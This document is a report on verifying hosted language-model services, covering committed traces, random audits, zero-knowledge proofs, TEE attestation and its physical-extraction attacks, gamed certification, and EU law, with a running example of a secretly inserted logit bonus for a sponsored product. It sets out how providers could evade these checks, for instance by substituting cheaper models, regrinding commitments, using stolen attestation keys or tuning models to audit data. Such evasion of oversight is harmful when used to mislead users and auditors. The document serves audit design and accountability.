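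If the verifier asks for fingerprints only after receiving an answer, the provider can send that one request to the real model and serve everyone else from a cheaper one. To prevent this, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) requires the provider to publish a commitment to the fingerprints with every answer, before it knows which positions the verifier will ask to see. In tests on three models with up to 9 billion parameters, the scheme rejected all 17 substitutes, including some trained to imitate the real model's fingerprints. It added at most 2.1% to the running time with 32 requests in a batch.

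*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) combines early commitment with checks deeper inside the model. The provider commits to the activations of every layer, then the verifier picks some layers and recalculates selected values from the weights. The verifier favours the layers whose changes affect the output most, but picks some at random so that the provider can't learn which layers are safe to tamper with. On LLaMA2-13B, the scheme added 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% to the verifier's, and it detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. The verifier can run without a GPU but needs the weights.

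The 96% is an average over attacks the researchers devised, including added noise and altered prompts. The verifier can find a change confined to one layer only by selecting that layer, so the average doesn't guarantee that the verifier will catch such a change. The checks apply to the model's calculations, and the reported tests don't include a provider that biases the choice of token after the last layer.

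### Auditing a random sample

If a check is too expensive to run on every answer, an auditor can run it on a few that the provider can't predict. Suppose a provider deviates on a share $a$ of requests, and a single check catches a deviating request with probability $d$. The chance that $n$ independent checks catch it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - ad)^n$$

If 1% of requests deviate and the check never misses, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen requests has a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one deviation. That chance is about the same whether the service handles a million requests or a billion. If the check catches only 1% of deviating requests, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks for the same chance.

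*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind for closed models. The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model it claims to serve. With every answer, it also sends a commitment to the logits it used to choose the tokens. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The proof must show that the answer follows from the committed logits. It also reveals how far those logits are from the full-precision model's, without exposing the weights to the auditor.

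The measured distances clearly separate honest from dishonest services. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, the logits moved more than a tenth of the probability to other tokens in only 0.017% of cases. The figure was 1.7% at 8 bits and 11% for the smaller Llama 3 8B. Single responses are harder to judge. With a threshold meant to give fewer than one false alarm in 100,000, the audit caught 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit responses and 42% to 99% of responses from a smaller model. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested only a few thousand requests.

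These rates make audits practical for catching a provider that cuts corners on many requests. If it sends a tenth of its requests to a much smaller model, about 70 audits give 95% confidence of catching it, even at the lowest detection rate. Guo and colleagues plan for a far weaker detector and suggest around 3,000 audits a day. Recording and committing to the logits cut the service's throughput by less than 1%.

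The researchers assume that the provider cheats to save money, and they exclude attacks that make an answer more expensive. Paid promotion doesn't fit this assumption because it doesn't make answers cheaper to produce. A provider that favoured B would have to commit to the adjusted logits, and the 0.69 bonus moves about 17% of the probability at the product's name, well above the one-tenth mark. But this shift occurs at only one token, and the audit flags a response only if enough of its tokens are out of line. An auditor who asked for the distance at that token alone would have much stronger evidence. The researchers didn't test this case.

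Random sampling also can't detect a policy aimed only at accounts unlike the auditor's, because $a$ is then zero however many checks the auditor runs. The auditor could instead sample real customers' requests, but would then have to protect the customers' privacy.

Guo and colleagues describe their framework as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype computes its proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave. This takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. Replacing the enclave with cryptography would remove the need to trust Intel, but each audit would require more computation.

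### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof could give that assurance without an enclave, by convincing anyone that an answer follows from a committed model while keeping the weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such systems work. The provider rewrites the model as equations between whole numbers and commits to the weights and intermediate values. The largest part of the work is matrix multiplication, where each result is a long sum. The sumcheck technique reduces a claim about a billion-term sum to about 30 rounds, each with a random challenge that a false claim is very unlikely to survive. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the provider proves that every value it used appears in an agreed table.

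Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value, and these can take up far more memory than the model. zkLLM, the leading system of 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take 18 days, since each new token would need its own proof.

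That estimate is now out of date, because newer systems prove a whole answer at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. The proof cost about 6.4 cents at public prices and took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. It covers the stopping rule and the choice of every token, with a seed derived from a number the customer supplies. An undeclared bonus for B would change the function, so the provider could not produce a valid proof.

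However, the provider must serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Its most likely next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and mathematics exams, so the practical loss may be small. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open models.

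Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. As Solberg describes it, the system produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters, of which only about 16 billion are used for each token) at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, each proof checks only one token, the most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage. It doesn't check sampling, and it still passes if a provider cuts a reply short.

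### Proving a few pieces

A provider can further reduce the computation needed by proving only part of the work. In September 2026, *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applied this approach to the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-2-70B, dividing its computation into 163 chunks. The provider commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next before it learns which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which connect to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random.

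Sealing the 163 chunks and proving five took 21 minutes, and verification took 46 seconds without the weights. The slowest step, running the whole-number version of the model, took another 13.5 hours for a context of at most eight tokens. The prototype handles only greedy decoding and doesn't hide the weights. Lim and Yong's company, TrueOpen, intends to use the protocol in its own inference network.

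The protection from checking three random chunks depends on how many of the 161 interior chunks are wrong. If half are wrong, as they might be after a crude substitution, the sample includes at least one of them about seven times in eight. If only one is wrong, the chance of sampling it is 3 in 161, or 1.9%, and it would take 160 independent audits to raise that chance to 95%.

Whether the audit catches hidden steering depends on where the provider makes the change. If the provider adjusts the logits after the last layer, the answer no longer matches the most likely token, and the proof of the final chunk fails every time. If it changes the values between two interior chunks so that the model prefers B, two chunks become invalid, and the audit catches the tampering only 3.7% of the time.

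The random choice of which chunks to check must come from outside the provider. If the software derives the sample from the provider's own commitment, a dishonest provider can alter the commitment and try again until the sample misses the bad chunks. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on a small model. With the settings used for the 70B model, the first attempt would usually succeed.

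*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to closed models that run on ordinary floating-point software. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, records intermediate values while serving the answer, and later proves a random selection of calculations and token choices. Each proof allows for the rounding error of the step it covers, so the provider doesn't have to serve a whole-number model. The largest complete demonstrations are still small, and one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half minutes.

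Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and changing one product name in a 300-token answer would still fall far below the limit. Song says the system doesn't try to prevent such small changes. But a secret change to the system prompt would make the proof fail, because the prompt is part of the commitment.

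### The methods side by side

| Method | What the verifier checks | Choice of tokens | Hidden steering | Who needs the weights | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Each token against a rerun with the same seed | Covered | Detectable with enough relevant tokens | Provider and verifier | One pass of the model per checked answer |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Activations against a rerun | Not covered | Steering vectors and hidden prompts, but not logit adjustments | Provider and verifier | One pass per checked answer, plus a little data per token |
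| TensorCommitments | Selected layers | Not tested | Changes within the selected layers | Provider and verifier | 0.97% more time for the provider |
| IMMACULATE | Distance from the full-precision model, on random requests | Covered | Not tested | Provider | Under 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times normal inference per audit |
| zkLLM | One full pass of the model | Not covered | Changes inside the model | Provider | 803 seconds for 13 billion parameters |
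| Sable | A complete answer from a whole-number model | Covered | Covered | Provider | 41 to 50 times normal inference |
| Seal, Then Sample | Five of 163 chunks | Greedy decoding only | Logit adjustments always, one altered interior chunk 1.9% of the time | Provider | 13.9 hours per inference at 70 billion parameters |
| FlashProve-Next | A random sample of calculations and tokens | Covered above a threshold | Hidden prompts, but not occasional token changes | Provider | About 450 seconds for 0.6 billion parameters |

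The costs come from different models, hardware and lengths of text, so only the large differences between them mean much.

For open models, Token-DiFR is the obvious place to start, since it checks the choice of tokens and takes about as much compute as processing the answer once. Customers of closed models can't use it because they have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt, but an inspector with confidential access to both could. The provider would have to keep the random seeds and a sample of its traffic, and the inspector would have to confirm that the reference copy has the same hash as the declared weights. This would take far less compute than a cryptographic proof, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

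## What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the consumer agency gets a receipt for one of its test answers about accounting software. The signature is valid, the measurement matches the published program, and the hash of the inference policy matches the one in the provider's log. The agency now has good evidence of which declared policy produced the answer. It still has to ask whether the hardware is trustworthy, whether the receipt covers everything that shaped the answer, and whether other users get the same treatment. It also has to ask what the model's certificate guarantees, if there is one, and whether the policy itself is acceptable.

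### Is the hardware trustworthy?

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had used physical access to extract attestation keys from current server processors, which also undermined GPU attestation. With such a key, a dishonest provider could run a program that adds 0.69 to product B's logit while signing a report for the approved software, and every check on the customer's side would pass.

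Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that Intel and AMD exclude active physical tampering from the threats their TEEs are meant to resist. Intel repeated that position after the attack, in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update, so the problem will probably last as long as the machines do. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees with the chip makers about what buyers were promised. He argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to resist. The chip makers' documents support the chip makers' position, but anyone who uses attestation to check an operator needs protection against physical tampering by that operator, which those documents exclude.

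How much this matters depends on who owns the machines. A small company that rents a server from a large cloud provider has no physical access to it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and concludes that trusting such a site is currently the most practical option. But the guards work for Google, so they offer less assurance when Google is the company being inspected.

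Ordinary attestation doesn't show which of these situations applies, because it identifies the software and the chip but not the building. Rezabek and colleagues would add a second signature from the TPM, a separate security chip in many servers that keeps its own record of what the machine loaded. The cloud company can issue a certificate for the TPM. Their protocol compares the TPM's record with the TEE's and checks that both come from the same physical machine. They built it for Intel TDX on Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet provide all the measurements the protocol needs.

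The protocol treats the data centre's owner as a disinterested third party, on the assumption that the owner would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering. That is plausible when the owner hosts somebody else's chatbot, but much less so when the owner would be hiding its own misconduct.

A simpler proposal is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a draft standard for such statements, which cloud companies or other platform owners would sign. The draft warns that a statement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and it has no built-in way to revoke one. Intel's tool makes each statement valid for five years by default. If the owner sold a server in the second year, the statement could keep naming the previous owner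 for three more years unless the operator reset the machine's identity. Even so, an inspector would find it useful to know whether the company under inspection controls the hardware.

If it does, stronger protection would have to be built into the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing AI chips in enclosures that wipe the signing keys if anyone tampers with them. Everyone relying on the keys would also have to trust the supply chain for the enclosures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that tamper-proofing still faces major technical challenges.

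For now, the best response is probably to approve specific machines and have someone other than their owner watch them. Meta already does part of this for WhatsApp's AI features by recording the identities of authorised host machines in an outside log. A key stolen from an unlisted machine should then be useless. But Meta writes the list, so a regulator checking Meta would also need site visits or an independent host.

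Governments can also order companies to cooperate in secret. The United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the Ritual engineer's essay. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The engineer speculates that a chip maker might have to hand over signing keys this way, but gives no example, and demanding keys goes well beyond demanding records. Still, the possibility is consistent with Ansari's judgement that attested inference only partly protects against a state-level deployer.

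### Was the whole path measured?

The agent in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment used GPT-5.1 through an outside API. The measured program can confirm that it has reached the genuine API, but the attestation doesn't cover the serving stack behind it, including OpenAI's instructions, routing and filters. Jin and colleagues say it is up to the verifier to decide whether to trust outside APIs. That is reasonable for an expert who reads the code, but a user who sees only a valid proof may not realise they have to decide.

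The developer's private agent loads after the measurement. If the measured program had a security flaw, the agent might be able to run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and other files that can't run as programs, which would reduce the risk but exclude agents that need their own code.

Late-loaded inputs also caused problems in a much larger system. Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, inside TEEs. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system before its launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 findings, eight of them high-severity.

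Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two flaws that an inspector who only checked signatures would have missed. The system loaded settings after the measurement, so an insider could have used them to run extra code, for instance to copy messages to another server, without invalidating the attestation. The measurement also left out tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, and a malicious host could have used false tables to reach protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the tables at startup. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues the audit found and partly resolved four. It chose not to address the other eight, which were minor, and gave its reasons.

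The best response is to check everything that loads late and include the result in the attestation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, says the servers now check each model and system prompt before loading it against a log run by Cloudflare, an outside company, and include the proofs in every attestation. The log also has categories for the thresholds used in integrity checks and for a list of trending topics, so it covers a good part of the inference policy. Meta promises to give researchers the programs but keeps the models and system prompts private, so outsiders can detect only that these have changed.

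Web search is harder to cover. When the assistant needs current information, a model inside the TEE writes a query of up to 100 characters and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search provider. The results return to the TEE and shape the answer. If a user asks about accounting software, the search provider therefore ranks the reviews outside the attested system. The app shows the query and the sources, but not why the search returned those sources. A receipt could include a hash of the retrieved text so an investigator could later confirm what the model had read. Verifying the search provider's ranking rule would still require separate evidence.

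### Did the policy apply to every user?

A provider could run attested, unsteered servers for customers who check and steered servers for everyone else. All the receipts from the attested servers would be genuine, and the agency, which always asks for proof, might never reach the steered ones.

Asking for proof after an answer arrives makes this harder, because the provider has to decide how to treat the request before it knows who will ask for proof. The Telegram demonstration by Jin and colleagues works this way. But most people will never ask, and a provider may be able to guess who will.

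*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between showing that certificates are authentic and showing that none are missing. It suggests that secure boot, which lets a machine start only approved software, might stop an operator from deleting a certificate or failing to produce one. But that works only on machines the inspector knows about. On undeclared machines, the chips themselves would have to block forbidden work, which again requires tamper-proof hardware.

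For consumer apps, a better option is to make the user's device refuse any server that fails the check, as WhatsApp does for Private Processing. Meta also sends requests through an outside relay and uses anonymous credentials so that it can't direct a particular person to a particular machine, which makes it much harder to single out one user.

A valid proof offers less protection against different treatment of whole groups. Trail of Bits noted that an attacker could target WhatsApp clients by region and that tracked attributes might pose a similar risk. It rated both findings as informational, its lowest category. The record users can export from the app lists their language and region, time zone and telephone country code. If the servers receive these details, an attested program could still apply a different rule in each country, and an inspector would have to read the program to find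 out. Meta also writes the app that performs the check. People who use a chatbot through an ordinary web page have weaker protection, because the provider supplies the page that would have to do the checking.

If an inspector can't rely on the app, comparing the number of receipts with billing records may help. If a provider billed customers for 10 million answers in a month but issued only 9.7 million receipts, it would have to explain the other 300,000. This comparison requires honest billing records and doesn't work for free services.

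The inspector could also ask randomly chosen customers to save their receipts, since some of them may belong to the group the provider is targeting. If 2% of customers were using the unattested service, a panel of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Does the certificate mean what it seems to?

A certificate can be cryptographically sound and still give a false impression of how a model behaves. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) examines schemes that certify a model without revealing it. In its main example, an auditor wants to know whether the model an insurance company uses to approve or deny claims is accurate, but the company doesn't want to show the model to anyone.

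The company publishes a commitment to the model and then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model is accurate enough on a set of test claims. When a customer later makes a claim, another proof shows that the same model made the decision, so the company can't pass the audit with one model and decide claims with another.

The first proof covers only one fixed set of test claims, but customers need the model to be accurate on new ones. If the company knows the test claims before it commits to a model, it can prepare a model that does well on those claims and badly on others. In one demonstration, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Other models appeared almost perfectly fair between men and women in the audit but were almost completely unfair on new data. Some of the attacks worked even when the company knew only a small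 part of the audit data, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data often failed to reveal them.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the verdict depends on how an auditor uses the scheme, because the papers suggest using public test data but don't describe the audit in enough detail. The cryptography in these schemes works as its designers intended.

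The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, so the exact figures may not carry over. The same gap could still affect the agency's brand test, because a provider that knew the prompts in advance could prepare a service that treats A and B equally on those prompts and favours B on others.

To close the gap, Luck and colleagues change the order of events. The provider commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only after that does the provider produce the proof. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$, allows a margin $\delta$ and tests $n$ cases. The model passes if its error rate on the sample is no more than $t+\delta$. The chance that a model with a true error rate above $t+2\delta$ passes is then at most

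$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With a 5% error limit, a margin of two percentage points and 10,000 test cases, the auditor accepts a measured error rate of up to 7%. A model whose true error rate is above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Halving the margin to one point requires 40,000 cases for the same confidence.

A provider that sees the test cases during one audit can prepare for them before the next, so this repair requires new cases each time unless the auditor can keep the old ones secret, as the Attestable Audits design is meant to allow. The guarantee also covers only the kind of data the auditor sampled. And the repair doesn't work for every property. For example, a proof that a company trained its model with a particular privacy method depends on training data that the company chose, a problem that Luck and colleagues leave open.

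### Is the policy acceptable?

Suppose the agency is satisfied on all these points. Its receipt shows that the provider ran the program it declared, which adds 0.69 to B's logit whenever the customer is a small business and B's maker is on the sponsor list. The rule is biased, but the proof that it ran is still valid. Camargo says that attestation can establish that a policy ran, but not that it is politically neutral, commercially fair, scientifically justified or legal. He proposes that authorised auditors review the policy separately.

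A genuine proof could make a bad service look more trustworthy, for instance if the developer of a financial news agent has found a way past the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend that users accept only guardrails that researchers and practitioners regard as best practice. This could work reasonably well for filters against toxic language, because people can compare their error rates on shared tests.

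Political framing is harder to test because there may be no correct answer. Camargo describes an assistant that answers a question about regulation by emphasising either consumer protection or the cost of compliance. Both answers can be factually defensible. He proposes benchmarks that would measure whether a service consistently favours one framing, without declaring either neutral. Someone with authority would still have to decide how strongly a service may favour one framing, and whether it matters if a government required it to.

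Reviewers may also be unable to tell what a policy does, even with full access to it. The rule for B is one line, but a steering vector is a long list of numbers, and a learned filter can have billions of weights. The provider may call a vector "helpful tone", but nobody can confirm that by reading the numbers. Plain English can be misleading too, as xAI's instructions to Grok showed in July 2025.

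The most practical response is to run the system with the component on and then off. An inspector with access to the attested software can keep the weights, prompt and sampler the same, which an outside tester can't do. In the running example, B's share would rise when the adjustment was on, and the inspector would know that the adjustment caused the rise. The same comparison works for a steering vector that nobody can interpret.

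However, this comparison can find only the effects that the inspector tests for. A vector that makes the assistant friendlier might also make it more willing to recommend expensive products, and a test of tone would miss this. The inspector would need a broad set of prompts that the provider hadn't seen, and would have to repeat the comparison whenever the vector's hash changed.

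## What existing law lets authorities ask

Only an inspector with a right of access can run a served system with a component on and then off. As of late 2026, several laws give authorities some access, but they differ in what they regulate, what they let authorities demand about serving, and how much proof of the answers they require.

| Rules | What the duties attach to | Serving-time information within reach | Who has to prove it |
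|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | A general-purpose model | Documents, answers to questions, access for testing | The developer documents, and the Commission may test |
| EU AI Act, system rules | The AI system built around a model | Access to the system, explanations from staff, records | The company answers, and officials may inspect |
| EU Digital Services Act | A very large online service | Data, explanations of algorithms, advertising records | The company, with a yearly outside audit |
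| US federal procurement | A language model that an agency buys | System prompts, filters, changes by resellers | The vendor, mostly through its own tests |
| California and New York frontier laws | A frontier model and its developer | Safety frameworks, incident reports | The developer, through its own statements |

None of them requires an attested receipt, or any other technical proof of which policy produced an answer.

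### Models and systems in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as it has stood since July 2026. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can become part of many products. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or recommendations, that can influence its surroundings.

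An assistant that recommends accounting software is therefore an AI system with a model inside it. System prompts, retrieval and filters seem to be part of the system rather than the model, although the boundary is not sharp. Neither definition mentions weights or makes clear whether Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different classifiers, are one model or two.

The Act also defines "provider" in its own way, as the firm that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. By that definition, Cursor is the provider of its coding assistant, even though the assistant's model began as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

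All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, share information with authorities and with firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. Most of the documentation covers training and testing. For the most advanced models, an annex to the Act also requires, where applicable, a description of how the software components fit together, which is about the closest the model rules come to covering the serving stack.

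A voluntary code of practice goes a little further. Its safety chapter commits signatories to report to the Commission's AI Office on each of their most advanced models, and the report should include the system prompt. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

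For ordinary chatbots, the system rules are fairly light. Since 2 August 2026, a chatbot has had to identify itself as automated, and generated content must carry machine-detectable marks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. A statistical watermark is one way to mark text, so the Act may encourage some providers to adjust logits.

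High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will face much heavier duties. The July amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. Once they apply, a company will have to watch for any "substantial modification", meaning a change that its original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The definition is not limited to retraining, so a new system prompt or routing rule could qualify.

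One of the Act's bans already depends directly on the serving stack. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't meant for this but could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the European Union's explanatory text, these can include safe prompt design, runtime guardrails and content filters, and they are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Of two services with identical weights, one could therefore be legal and the other banned because only the first has a working filter. This is the nearest the Act comes to making an ordinary chatbot company show that part of its inference policy works, and it covers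 only sexual material.

### What the Commission can demand

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Its main powers over models are in Articles 91 and 92.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any further information needed to show compliance with the model rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, and may ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

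The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Monitoring after release touches on serving, but Mondaq's list of subjects does not include system prompts or steering.

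The Commission's powers over models would be poorly suited to investigating hidden brand promotion. The Commission could reasonably ask for a system prompt that limits dangerous answers, because that is part of how the developer manages serious risks. But adding 0.69 to the logit of an accounting product has little to do with the developer's duty to manage those risks. Testing through an API could also miss the promotion, as it would have missed Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026.

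The newer powers over systems fit better. The July amendments put the AI Office in sole charge of two kinds of system, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. The first is a system whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is a system that is, or is built into, an online platform or search engine that the EU has designated as very large. ChatGPT is both. National authorities supervise most other systems, including products that an integrator builds on another company's model.

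Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI system, explain it, and keep relevant data and documents. The Office can also appoint outside experts and inspect the company on site or remotely. During an inspection, officials may copy records in any form and question staff. They can enter premises only in the EU, so for servers elsewhere they would depend on remote inspections and access orders. The Office can use some of these powers before a formal investigation begins.

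An inspector could plausibly use them to obtain the history of a system prompt, the routing rules or the program that adjusts logits, and to have an engineer run the system with that adjustment turned off. But Article 75a doesn't define "access", and nobody has yet tested how far it extends.

The AI Office can enforce an inspection or a binding request by charging a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company may decline to answer what the Act calls a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading.

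The AI Office can use all of this only to check compliance with the AI Act, which imposes few requirements on ordinary chatbots. The Office could therefore pursue hidden promotion only as a possible breach of the Act, most obviously of its ban on manipulation.

### Would a small hidden push be illegal manipulation?

Suppose the maker of product B pays a provider to add 0.69 to B's logit, and the provider doesn't tell users. Article 5(1)(a) bans this only if it meets every part of the following test.

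1. **Someone markets the system in the EU, puts it into service there or uses it.** A public assistant available in Europe clearly meets this condition.
2. **The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.** Users can read every word of the recommendation but can't perceive the change in probability behind it, so "subliminal" is arguable. Hiding the payment makes "purposefully deceptive" the better argument.
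3. **The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.** Users lack a relevant fact, but they can still compare prices and read reviews. The word "appreciably" gives the provider room to argue.
4. **People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.** The adjustment changes the recommendation for about 17 users in 100, and some of them will presumably buy B because of it. With the random seeds and an unadjusted copy of the system, an inspector could estimate which users these were.
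5. **This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.** A firm that buys its second choice of accounting software will usually suffer some inconvenience and perhaps a modest cost.

The case would probably fail on the harm condition. The harm can fall on a group, so an authority might try to add up small losses across many customers, but Article 5 doesn't set out a method for doing that. The same small push of 0.69 could still be illegal in a more serious decision, for example if it steered people towards a ruinous loan or away from urgent medical treatment.

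A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It might apply to Camargo's example of a service that steers receptive users more strongly, but only if one of those causes made them receptive. It too requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The AI Act leaves consumer law in place, which looks more promising against hidden promotion. EU rules already ban paid placement in search results without clear disclosure, and an authority does not have to show that anyone suffered significant harm. It is less certain that a sentence in a chatbot's answer counts as a search result. The rules also protect only consumers, so they would not cover a company buying accounting software.

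### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services by what they do and how many people use them, so its duties apply whichever model a service runs. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service to receive such a designation. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

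OpenAI must assess the systemic risks that arise from the service's design, functioning and use, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The assessment extends to related systems, including algorithms, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The DSA requires an assessment at least once a year and before a company launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. A major change to the inference policy could therefore require an assessment even if the weights stayed the same.

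Hidden promotion of one accounting product would hardly be a systemic risk, but a general practice of selling favourable treatment in answers might be, because consumer protection is among the rights the assessment must consider. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, since this affects which publishers people see.

Regulators can demand data to check compliance and ask a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. This wording easily covers a router, a retrieval rule or a logit adjustment. An independent auditor must also examine the service every year. This audit gives more assurance than a company's own statement, but OpenAI will pay the auditor, and once a year is infrequent for a system whose instructions can change in an afternoon.

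Outside researchers get two kinds of access. Those who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks or to judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group, is using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This second kind of access is probably less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most conversations with a chatbot are private.

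The advertising rules may matter more to the consumer agency. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and keep a public repository of the ads. If B's maker paid for a higher logit, the authorities could argue that the resulting recommendation was an advertisement and belonged in the repository. OpenAI would write the entries itself, so a secret arrangement would not appear there, but it might leave invoices and a contract that an auditor could find without understanding the serving code.

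These duties had not yet started at the beginning of December 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine give January 2027 as the start, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December as the compliance deadline. The dates differ by only days, since the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports a four-month compliance period.

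Enforcement will probably be slow as well. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) estimates that DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. An operator could remove a logit adjustment on the first day of an investigation, so investigators would need either an early order to preserve records or a log the operator already kept. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover.

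For an AI system that is itself a designated search engine, the European Union's July regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the first place to look. But authorities may use information obtained under one of the two European laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a DSA audit uncovered B's logit adjustment, the AI Office would presumably have to request the evidence again before using it in a manipulation case.

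### Does the designation cover chat without search?

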